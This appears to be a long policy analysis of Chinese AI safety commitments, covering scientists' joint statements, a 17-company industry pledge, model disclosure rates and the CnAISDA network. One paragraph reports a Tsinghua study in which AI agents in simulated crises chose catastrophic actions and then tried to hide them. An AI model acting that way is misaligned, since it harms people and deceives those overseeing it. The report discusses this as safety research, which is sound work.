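| Andrew Yao | Heads Tsinghua's College of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Xi Jinping praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter | 4 of 4 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering | 4 of 4 |
| Xue Lan | Directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet | 3 of 4 |
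| Fu Ying | Leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | 3 of 4 |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Member of a national committee on AI governance | 3 of 4 |

Yao and Zhang also signed in London. Xue and Fu are policy experts, not AI scientists, and are probably the group's most useful members when it seeks something from a ministry. The Shanghai signatories included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. One of them, Wei Kai, also chaired a working group in the industry body behind the domestic safety pledge of December 2024.

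Several of these scientists have made similar statements without foreign co-authors. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng has told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. In April 2026 he co-wrote an editorial for *National Science Review*, a journal that the Chinese Academy of Sciences sponsors.

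The central idea of the Venice statement, that AI safety is a global public good, may have come from China. Xue led the drafting of a Chinese report from July 2024 that used this phrase, two months before the Venice signatories adopted it. Chinese professors have therefore done more than sign Western documents.

Still, much of this record comes from about half a dozen people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Yao, Zhang and Zeng among its contributors. Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zhou Bowen sat on the steering committee for the exchange behind the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Because of this overlap, five dialogues, a global report and a Singapore consensus don't by themselves show that alarm is spreading through Chinese science.

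### How widely other Chinese experts share the concern

The dialogues attract people who are already worried, so they can't show how common the worry is among Chinese experts. There are also signs of it in Chinese research. Singer and colleagues write that technical work on AI safety in China had noticeably increased by 2023, and that some of it dealt explicitly with catastrophic risks.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes two papers from early 2025 on how people or weaker models could supervise more capable AI systems. The researchers worked at Alibaba, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu. A company might want such methods simply to make its products follow instructions, so the papers are better evidence that the researchers were interested in the problem than that they were alarmed by it.

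Officials can sound as if they agree with the scientists. In March 2025 Chen Changsheng, who helped draft the government's annual work report, told a press conference that AI should develop "under the premise of ensuring safety", according to Concordia AI. Most Chinese officials would probably read this as a stock phrase that has never stopped a project, although it literally makes safety a condition of development. A scientist who wants training to halt until somebody has approved a safety case is asking for much more.

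The work report added references to large models and to AI in robots but did not address AI safety. Concordia AI found this unsurprising, because the government presents the report at annual meetings that focus on the economy. The omission is still a reason not to assume that Yao's views reflect the government's.

Zhu Songchun, another prominent Chinese scientist, sees the problem differently from the signatories. Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has long argued that large language models imitate intelligence as a parrot imitates speech and won't lead to general intelligence. Zhu has also urged the government to give general AI the priority it once gave nuclear weapons and satellites. If Zhu is right about language models, pausing their development would do little to protect people. A third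 of the research budget would also be a lot to spend on safety if general AI is a national mission on that scale.

Security experts also worry about falling behind other countries. In a December 2024 essay, a researcher at a think tank close to China's national security authorities listed this as a danger, along with the risk that AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction. The researcher called for AI to be controllable but didn't discuss how people might lose control of it. This combination of views is also common in Washington, and it leads more easily to a policy of careful racing than to a pause.

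### From statements to policy

In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the announcement of the Venice statement, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' results in making policy. Zhang is well placed to know, but he helped found the dialogues and didn't name any rule that changed. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the Beijing participants presented their red lines. This is also the organisers' account, and the officials may have done so out of politeness.

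A better-documented trace is a commentary in *China Information Security*, a journal that a government cybersecurity body oversees. In it, experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, explained the AI safety framework that a Chinese standards committee had published in September 2024. Concordia AI found that they called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and quoted the warning from Venice. So people who interpret official standards had read the statement and considered it respectable enough to cite. But the Venice meeting took place in the same month the framework came out, so it can hardly have shaped the text and at most affected how readers understood it.

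Similar wording is weak evidence of influence. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) calls for AI to always remain under human control, which resembles the wording of the dialogues' statements. But the science ministry's ethical norms included nearly the same requirement in 2021, two years before the first dialogue, and Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that published them. The most influential signatories were already advising the government before IDAIS existed, so it's difficult to say what the meetings added.

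The dialogues may have helped create a Chinese AI safety institution. According to Singer and colleagues, Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng were encouraged by their contacts abroad and by the new British and American safety institutes to press for a Chinese counterpart, which appeared in February 2025 as the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer and colleagues consider this a significant victory for people who had warned about catastrophe for years. They also think the government supported the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and that the government's immediate priority remained economic growth.

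None of this evidence links a Chinese rule to an IDAIS statement. The dialogues could still have influenced policy, since governments rarely cite the origins of their policies and Chinese policymaking is more opaque than most. But without such a link, claims about the dialogues' influence rest largely on the accounts of people who took part in them.

### Applying the four questions

The statements bind almost nobody, because most signatories can only advise. Yao can decide what the institutes under Yao study, and a company founder can decide what the company releases. Up to 2025, the company signatories came from Zhipu, ByteDance, StepFun and a smaller firm, RealAI. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot signed any of the first four statements, and those companies also stayed out of the Seoul commitments. The executives whom the scientists met in Beijing included Kai-Fu Lee, whose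 company 01.AI later missed the Seoul deadline.

A Chinese academic who joins foreigners in asking for limits on a strategic technology could in principle lose funding or official trust, and younger researchers have less protection than a Turing Award winner. But the best-known signatories have suffered no visible harm, and signing no longer seems risky for people like Yao, if it ever was. Xi's letter to Yao came within months of the Beijing statement. Tsinghua, whose president is likely to be a Party official, has advertised the London statement on at least two of its websites, including in Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

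Chinese officials may also approve of such statements because they are useful to China. China gains from looking responsible, and the Venice statement's call to separate safety work from geopolitical competition suits a government that objects to American export controls. A Chinese scientist might sign such a text for the foreign contacts and prestige, even without caring about extinction.

The passages that are less convenient for China are harder to explain that way. International audits and checks on training runs would be intrusive for a secretive state. The London statement says delays are particularly important for powerful open-weight models, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. American companies that keep their weights private would give up less. A Chinese scientist's call for a delay that would hurt Chinese companies is still only words, but it is more convincing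 than a general call for cooperation.

The scientists' research is better evidence of what they believe than their statements are. In March 2025 a team that included Xu Wei, vice dean of Yao's institute at Tsinghua and later a signatory in Shanghai, published *Nuclear Deployed*, a study of how AI agents behave in simulated wars, pandemics and similar crises. The team ran 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models and found that many chose catastrophic actions without a malicious prompt and then tried to hide them. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. Such research takes staff and computing time that could have made models more capable, and other scientists can try to repeat it. A laboratory that did not care about safety might do one such study for publicity, but it would have less reason to keep doing them.

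Outsiders can check fairly well whether the scientists take the danger seriously, and there is strong evidence that Yao and several others do. It is harder to check whether anyone has acted on their demands, because most of the demands are for institutions that do not exist. The request to spend a third of research budgets on safety is an exception. Executives from Zhipu and ByteDance signed it in 2024, and either company could show whether it has complied by publishing the percentage it spends on safety.

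## The 17-company pledge and what its signatories published

On 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, which had not joined the Seoul commitments. Concordia AI called it the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken, but the pledge commits companies to much less than the Seoul text does.

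The pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium under the guidance of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), runs the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. The pledge is voluntary, but the companies made it to a body closely tied to one of their regulators.

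Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes that CAICT officials led working groups in the alliance in 2019 and 2020 that made recommendations and drew up an industry "self-discipline" pledge. Those recommendations later formed the basis of binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in December 2024 therefore had some reason to expect that its promises might one day become binding.

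The signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) include Baidu, Huawei, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, the security company 360, the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and two state-owned telecoms groups. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed through a subsidiary, Volcano Engine. DeepSeek also signed, but an English copy of the list calls it "DeepQuest". Moonshot and StepFun, two of China's leading start-ups, are missing, though the list covers only the "first companies" to sign and others may have joined later.

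### What the companies promised

The pledge has six parts:

1. Put someone in charge of AI safety, set up a specialist team, define "realistic" risk baselines and manage risks from development through to deployment. Companies also promise appropriate precautions when they release open-source models.
2. Have experts try to make each model misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming, before releasing or updating it. For large models, the tests should concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
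3. Protect training data against tampering, encrypt business data and prevent models from leaking private information.
4. Test the security of the hardware and software that AI systems run on, and prepare for emergencies.
5. Disclose safety measures, describe what each model can and cannot do, and inform the public of potential risks.
6. Research safety at the frontier, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and publish the findings.

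Singer found that some of the Chinese pledge's language was identical to the Seoul text and concluded that Seoul had probably inspired it directly. Both documents call for red-teaming, openness about what models can do, and staff responsible for safety at each company. The Chinese pledge has more detail on data and infrastructure, and a specific line on open-source releases.

The pledge has no thresholds of the kind that the Seoul commitments require. The nearest equivalent is the "risk baseline", which each company defines for itself. The pledge does not specify what should happen to a model that fails to meet its baseline, and it includes no promise to halt development or withhold a model.

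If a signatory's new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the Seoul text would require the company to withhold the model until a safeguard worked. Under the Chinese pledge, the company could release the model as soon as it had a process for dealing with the risk and had informed the public about it, possibly in the model's service agreement.

The pledge does not mention biological weapons, and it mentions attacks mainly as a threat to a company's own systems. The signatories sell AI in the fields the pledge lists for testing. A hospital would want to know that a model gives reliable medical answers before buying it, so a company would have reason to test for this even if it had never worried about a catastrophe.

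According to Concordia AI, CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that CAICT knew of more demanding commitments and wanted Chinese companies to study them. Concordia AI took the request as a sign of serious intent, though it noted that the pledge was unenforceable.

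### The July 2025 version

CAICT issued a revised text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the conference has strong political backing and that Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks. Yu launched the revised text on the first afternoon with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government think tank. Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton attended the session.

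The new text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), appeared under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its first five promises are nearly unchanged. A new seventh promise covers international cooperation, public education and help for people with less access to AI.

The sixth promise changed the most. Companies would now assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", which the text does not identify. The revision also dropped the passage about agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements". CAICT presented the revision as adding the prevention of frontier risks, and AI Frontiers described the commitments as slightly expanded. Those descriptions are fair for misuse, but the new version is weaker on loss of control. It came out in the same month as the scientists'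 Shanghai statement on that danger. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter paragraph, but that doesn't explain why they cut this passage rather than another.

The Chinese version of the pledge describes self-discipline as essential for winning the trust of society, while the English version refers to the trust of "the international community". CAICT later reported that foreign participants had highly praised China's efforts to get leading companies to make voluntary commitments. The drafters clearly wanted foreign approval, among other things, but this does not make the promises insincere.

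DeepSeek's absence from the second round, which AI Frontiers described as conspicuous, may mean less than it seems to. The text CAICT published names no company signatories and describes CnAISDA's members as making the commitments. CnAISDA's founding members were universities, laboratories and think tanks, so DeepSeek could not have launched the text as one of them. The revision also did not cancel DeepSeek's signature from December 2024. It would be significant if DeepSeek had refused a request from CAICT to endorse the new version, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

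CAICT said it would next work with the signatories on disclosure and on testing to verify their work. DeepSeek and other large signatories reportedly described their progress on a CAICT website in July 2025. If these self-reports answered the questions CAICT asked in March, they would cover teams and datasets more than results for particular models. The alliance does not appear to have published an assessment of which companies kept which promises, and the July 2025 text seems to be the latest version of the pledge.

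In January 2026, 13 months after the pledge, CAICT published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance"). CAICT wrote in the preface that defences were still at an exploratory stage, that safety testing was getting harder, and that industry urgently needed a comprehensive and systematic framework for action. This suggests that the pledge had not given companies a clear idea of what to do, although CAICT may have written it to introduce a new framework of its own, as think tanks often do.

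### Political safety and catastrophic risk

Singer saw the pledge as part of a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in China and the West that powerful AI needs safeguards. Singer also thought it fitted a pattern in which China launches a domestic project, framed in the Communist Party's own vocabulary, shortly before joining an international one. In October 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the declaration at Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park. If the pattern held, the December pledge would move many more Chinese companies towards joining the Seoul commitments. Only two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined before the Paris summit, and both then missed the deadline.

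Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, challenged this interpretation four days after the July relaunch. Colville argued that Western readers were projecting their own idea of safety onto the word *anquan*, which in the pledge mainly means political security.

Colville's main evidence is a set of technical standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025. Like the pledge, they call for red-teaming. A developer has to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least once a month, and use it to check for 31 main risks. The first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One of the bodies that drafted the standards also helped write a set of sample questions that treTaiwan's democratisation as harmful to national unity and advocacy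 of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to these standards. Work on them had begun by February 2024, so the companies knew the standards were coming when they signed the pledge that December. Colville concludes that the standards are probably a fair guide to what the companies meant by safety.

Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots (Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1) in English whether they could recommend any exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and gave a standard statement about the government's work to protect the traditions of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also promoted official ones. When Colville gave Zhipu's model one of the sample questions about Taiwan, it replied that there was no such thing as a democratisation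 process there.

These answers show that political controls affect the models even when a foreigner asks an innocent question in English. Colville didn't ask about help with biological weapons, so the answers don't show whether the companies test for that too. The test was also small, with three chatbots and a couple of questions, though its results would surprise few people who follow Chinese AI.

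The overlap between the drafters of the standards and the signatories is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show what the pledge means. The pledge contains nothing about socialist values or national unity. Much of it concerns leaked data, insecure servers and unreliable answers, which worry companies everywhere. A company could easily care about all of these, censor its chatbot because the law requires it, and have some researchers who worry about loss of control. *Anquan* covers all of this, so we can't tell from the word alone how the company divides its effort.

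Colville's evidence shows how a company could keep the pledge without doing anything new. A company that already puts 2,000 mostly political and legal questions to its models could count this as red-teaming before release. It could also set its risk baseline at whatever the regulator accepts. The pledge also asks for tests of reasoning and of performance in fields such as medicine, but product teams would probably run those anyway. The text would allow all of this because it never specifies a dangerous ability that companies must test for.

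Singer's evidence of convergence is mostly similar wording. The similarity makes it likely that the drafters had read the Seoul text and wanted to look compatible with it, but it is weak evidence of what companies do with a model the week before release. Singer acknowledged the missing red lines at the time. By October 2025, in an AI Frontiers article written with colleagues, Singer treated compliance as a key indicator of how seriously Chinese developers took safety.

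### How often developers publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, has made the broadest public attempt to measure what Chinese developers disclose. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the study, gives these results:

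| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

A release counted towards the 31 only if SemiAnalysis could match a published safety evaluation to that model. A general statement about the company's approach to safety was not enough. Another 13 releases belong to neither the 31 nor the 813, presumably because the developer had disclosed something about safety but no result for the model itself.

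The nine companies are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. Seven of them signed the December 2024 pledge, directly or through a subsidiary. Moonshot and StepFun were not among the first signatories, and the count excludes the other ten companies that signed, including Huawei. The count therefore covers China's leading model developers and only roughly represents the pledge's signatories.

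The low figures don't prove that the companies broke the pledge. It requires them to test models before release but not to publish the results, so a company could test every model thoroughly and still comply while keeping all the results private. The companies did promise to disclose their safety measures and to inform the public of potential risks, though they may put the risk information in a service agreement. SemiAnalysis cannot see private tests, and some companies have probably run many.

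The total of 857 releases may also make the record look worse than it is. Developers often release one model in several sizes and in versions adapted for coding or conversation, and one safety report might reasonably cover all of them. Many of the releases also predate the pledge, and some predate ChatGPT. The reported figures do not separate releases before December 2024 from later ones, so they cannot show whether signing changed anything.

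A rough calculation shows how much these problems could matter. Suppose that half of the releases came after the pledge, that the count includes five versions of each underlying model, and that all 31 published results belong to different models from after the pledge. These assumptions are invented, and the last one is very generous to the companies. Under them, companies would have released about 86 models since the pledge, and 36% of those would have a published safety result. Only about 10% would have had one by launch, even if all nine early results were from this period. So the true disclosure rate since the pledge could be ten times the headline figure, and most models would still have no published result.

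As reported, the count covers safety evaluations in general, so a test of whether a chatbot avoids offensive answers could count as much as a test of whether it helps with biological weapons. The number of releases with published results on catastrophic risks could therefore be well below 31. Some releases are hard to classify. GLM-5.3's model card, for example, has scores for hacking ability but none for its safeguards.

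No one seems to have made a comparable count for American developers, so the 3.6% figure shows that Chinese companies disclose little, but not that they disclose less than American ones. American companies also release small models and variants without separate safety reports, so their figure under the same rule would be well short of 100%.

In a much smaller comparison, companies did not divide neatly by country. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records which of seven developers answered a survey for its safety index in July 2025. Zhipu, OpenAI and xAI replied, while DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Answering a survey is a poor measure of openness, since a company may have published the same information elsewhere, but Zhipu's reply shows that the Chinese signatories differ among themselves.

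Fast releases may partly explain why only nine of the 31 results were available at launch. An essay in the newsletter Interconnects, also titled *GLM-5.3*, estimates that Zhipu usually releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. It suggests that Chinese laboratories keep raising their benchmark scores during the time American ones spend on testing before release. It also puts Elon Musk's SpaceXAI closer to the Chinese laboratories, so the difference isn't purely national. If the estimate is right, a safety team at a company like Zhipu has very little time to find problems before release, and its colleagues have a strong commercial reason not to wait for its results.

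### Applying the four questions to the pledge

Each signatory can bind only itself, and ByteDance may not have done even that, because a subsidiary signed for it. The best reason to take the December pledge seriously is that Chinese regulators, including the ministry behind the alliance, could turn it into law, as regulators did with the alliance's earlier work. The 2025 revision did not move the pledge closer to law, and its text still describes the pledge as industry self-regulation.

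Companies paid nothing to sign the pledge. Safety teams and tests cost money, but the pledge sets no minimum for either, and a company could meet much of it with staff it already employed to satisfy the censors. Refusing may have hurt a company more than signing, because the invitation came from a body close to the industry ministry. If so, a signature is evidence that a company wanted good relations with the ministry, and weaker evidence that it was worried about catastrophe than a freely chosen signature would be. Moonshot and StepFun don't seem to have suffered for not being on the first list, but it isn't known whether anyone asked them to join.

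A company indifferent to safety would very probably have signed the pledge too, because most of the promises describe things that regulators or customers already wanted. The main exceptions are the promises to take precautions with open-source models and to study uncontrollable behaviour in agents, which such a company would have had less reason to make. The promise about agents was removed in the first revision.

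Outsiders can see little of what followed the pledge. If the signatories answered CAICT's request of March 2025, CAICT knows how each of them organises its safety team and what it tests for. Publishing those answers in full, with results for named models, would be more informative than a third version of the pledge. Publication would do little harm to companies that had done the work but would embarrass the others.

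## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose name appears on the revised company pledge, launched in February 2025 as a network of eight Chinese institutions. Its leaders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, which are government-backed bodies for studying and reducing AI risks. Outsiders disagree about its purpose, and it does not test models itself, as the British and American institutes do.

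### Outside the international network

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park. China attended and signed the summit's declaration, which supported an "internationally inclusive" research network on frontier AI safety. But China was not among the governments that agreed in Seoul the following May to build a network of institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, but some Chinese experts joined individual sessions.

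*What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, offers three possible reasons without choosing between them. The Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow to create an unfamiliar kind of body. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Whatever the reason, China lacked the kind of institution that the members had, so even a government with no interest in catastrophic risk had a motive to create one.

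Chinese delegates resented the arrangement. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended several side events at the Paris summit, they saw the network as an attempt to standardise AI model testing within the West and leave China out. Some Chinese experts worried that exclusion would push China into building a rival system.

### Rival bids and a launch in Paris

In June 2024, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised the idea of a Chinese institute on a panel at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and several of the Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. A month later the Third Plenum, a Communist Party meeting that sets economic and social plans for the next five years, called for an AI safety "supervision and regulation system". The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international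 relations, none of which requires an institute that tests for catastrophic risks. Some observers still took the phrase as a hint that one was coming.

Chinese institutions then began to compete for the role. One group appeared in Shanghai in July and another in Beijing in September, and several websites claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and later led the Beijing group. In September, Zeng showed a United Nations audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The network's name is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA adopted five months later, so at least part of the plan existed by then. The Beijing and Shanghai groups are not among CnAISDA's members, although Zeng is one of its listed experts.

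CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue Lan, who chaired the event, said that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would represent China in dealings with the other institutes. *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by Xue's institute at Tsinghua, reports that more than 60 experts attended and 140,000 people watched online. It lists no minister among the distinguished guests, who included the head of an industry ministry laboratory and Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and a Tsinghua professor. A Chinese vice premier attended the summit as Xi Jinping's special envoy, but the government delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs.

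### Members and leading figures

| Member | What it is | Connection to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University in Beijing | Provides CnAISDA's address and telephone number |
| Peking University | University in Beijing | Led a 2025 paper on deception by AI systems |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Employs Zeng Yi |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research centre | Tests models and hosts conferences |
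| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research centre | Tests models and co-wrote a framework for managing severe risks |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute headed by Andrew Yao | Helped organise the Paris launch |
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Tests models and runs the company pledge |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Body under the industry ministry | Little known work on frontier risks |

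CCID is unlike the other members. It supports more than twenty industry organisations, including the semiconductor association, and does some work for the military industry. The fullest study of CnAISDA is a June 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer and colleagues, who suggest that CCID may provide administrative help or may represent the interests of industrial development among members more interested in safety. No AI company is a member of CnAISDA.

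The three best-known figures are Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, all of whom had signed the scientists' joint warnings. Fu, a former diplomat, has been the main public voice, although CnAISDA's website did not mention her when Singer and colleagues examined it. Yao brings scientific authority, and Xue brings ties to the State Council. The website also features Zeng, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua. At the launch, it listed ten experts without their roles and named no director. A foreign institute seeking a joint test would therefore have had many eminent people to approach, but no one clearly in charge.

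### A network without its own staff

In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect the different priorities of foreign and domestic audiences. The Chinese name ends with *wangluo* (网络), meaning "network", which describes the body better than "association" does.

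CnAISDA's leaders said from the start that it had government support. Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre for innovation at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was the first official to confirm this publicly. He told a conference in July 2025 that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", according to Concordia AI. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the commission was the sponsor, and Huo's speech makes this more plausible but doesn't confirm it. "Support" could mean anything from regular funding to permission to use China's name abroad.

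The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. It and its American counterpart are government bodies that test whether models can, for example, help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither began with the power to block a model's release, so CnAISDA's lack of legal authority is less unusual than its lack of money and testers.

American support for such work has been uneven. Soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the American institute's founding director resigned, and in June the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the center kept many of its main functions, and in 2026 it assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2. CnAISDA has published no such assessment of any model.

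China's choice of a network is not evidence of bad faith, since Canada, France and India also assembled their institutes from existing organisations. A network also let the Chinese government avoid choosing between rival institutions in Beijing and Shanghai. Geopolitechs gives a less flattering version of this explanation, in which Chinese research institutions had no agreed leader on AI safety and the government either had not decided what it wanted or preferred the status quo.

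The association's network structure does not explain its lack of a budget, however. Eight institutions can easily share a small office and a few employees, and the cost would be trivial for a government that spends heavily on AI.

### The founding text

The document CnAISDA presented in Paris makes six proposals for international cooperation. One calls for scientific agreement on risks and red lines, and for governments and scientists to "set early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". The scientists' Venice statement, which Yao signed, had proposed such thresholds five months earlier, so the idea probably came to CnAISDA through its founders.

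The Chinese version is less demanding. It calls for early warning about AI systems that may bring catastrophic or existential risks but leaves out "thresholds". A threshold has to be specified in advance, and without one a committee can give a warning in general terms. The difference may be only a loose translation. Neither version specifies a number or who would choose one. AI Frontiers describes the document as establishing early-warning thresholds, but the document only proposes that others set them.

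Even so, the founders mentioned existential risk at a notable time. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and Chinese attendees noticed that the mood had shifted from safety towards development and innovation. If the founders had only wanted to please their hosts, they could have left existential risk out.

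The founding text also says the world should be able to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models", which is hard to reconcile with the open weights that many Chinese developers publish. In an article for the *South China Morning Post* about the launch, Fu defended open models, accepting that they may be easier to misuse but arguing, against Yoshua Bengio, that openness helps people find problems. The founding text does not explain how a government would stop a dangerous open model from spreading. The obvious answer is to test the model before release and withhold it if necessary, but that would require someone in China with the power to do so.

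### The Entity Listing of the Beijing Academy

The founding text calls on AI safety institutes around the world to work together. In March 2025, a month after the association's launch, the US Commerce Department made this harder by putting BAAI on its Entity List. The listing generally stops organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. The usual justification for a listing is a tie to foreign military activity.

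Americans can still talk to BAAI, but AI Frontiers points out that the line between what is and isn't allowed is unclear on a technical subject like AI. An American researcher could probably listen to a BAAI scientist's conference talk without difficulty. But if the researcher wanted to send the scientist software for testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack, a cautious university would ask its lawyers first, and they might advise against it even if it were legal. The delay alone would lead many researchers to find another partner.

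BAAI is also a particularly inconvenient member to lose. CnAISDA has no testers of its own, so a joint test would have to go through one of its members. Singer and colleagues name only BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT as members that had done substantial safety evaluations. BAAI had already worked with Singapore on red-teaming, and *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes BAAI as closely involved in the scientists' international dialogues.

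The listing makes CnAISDA's record harder to interpret. A lack of joint tests with Americans could be due to American law and politics as much as to Chinese reluctance, especially as members of Congress had also proposed restricting AI research with China. The listing is a weaker explanation for a lack of joint tests with countries such as Singapore, and it has nothing to do with whether CnAISDA has a budget or tests Chinese models at home.

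### A first step or a cheap seat

Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as a victory for Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, and argue that it gives them a recognised platform at home and abroad. On this view, its lack of resources in 2025 matters little, because a modest institution with official approval can grow if an accident or an alarming new model changes the leaders' minds. The British institute, for example, grew out of an earlier taskforce.

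A sceptic would say that the Chinese government gained a place in international discussions while committing to almost nothing. CnAISDA launched abroad, with a website that most Chinese citizens would struggle to read, and took on no duties at home. The Third Plenum had called for a system of supervision, but AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA was more of an "engagement platform". Such a platform allows China to take part in discussions about testing models while Chinese companies release them as before.

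Both accounts can be right, because the first is mainly about the founders and the second is about the government. Singer and colleagues consider the founders' concern authentic and the government's motive mainly diplomatic. If the founders have since persuaded the government to do more, CnAISDA should have acquired staff, money or a role in testing Chinese models. If the government only wanted the seat, CnAISDA should be most active when foreigners are present.

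### Activity since the launch

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on safety. Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president, warned there that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT and its industry alliance, rather than CnAISDA, ran a website that listed five new signatories to the company pledge, including the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and summarised 43 common practices for carrying it out. Concordia AI found these summaries too generic to reveal much about any one company.

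In October 2025 CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, and AI Frontiers concluded that it had taken "little substantive action" on potentially global risks.

Very little is documented after that. CnAISDA's website was online in April 2026, when MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, consulted it for the report *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). CnAISDA's only publicly recorded event between October 2025 and early December 2026 seems to be a closed-door evening meeting on 18 July 2026, again during the Shanghai conference. There is no public evidence from this period of a budget, permanent staff, a model test, a research publication or a joint exercise with a foreign institute under CnAISDA's name.

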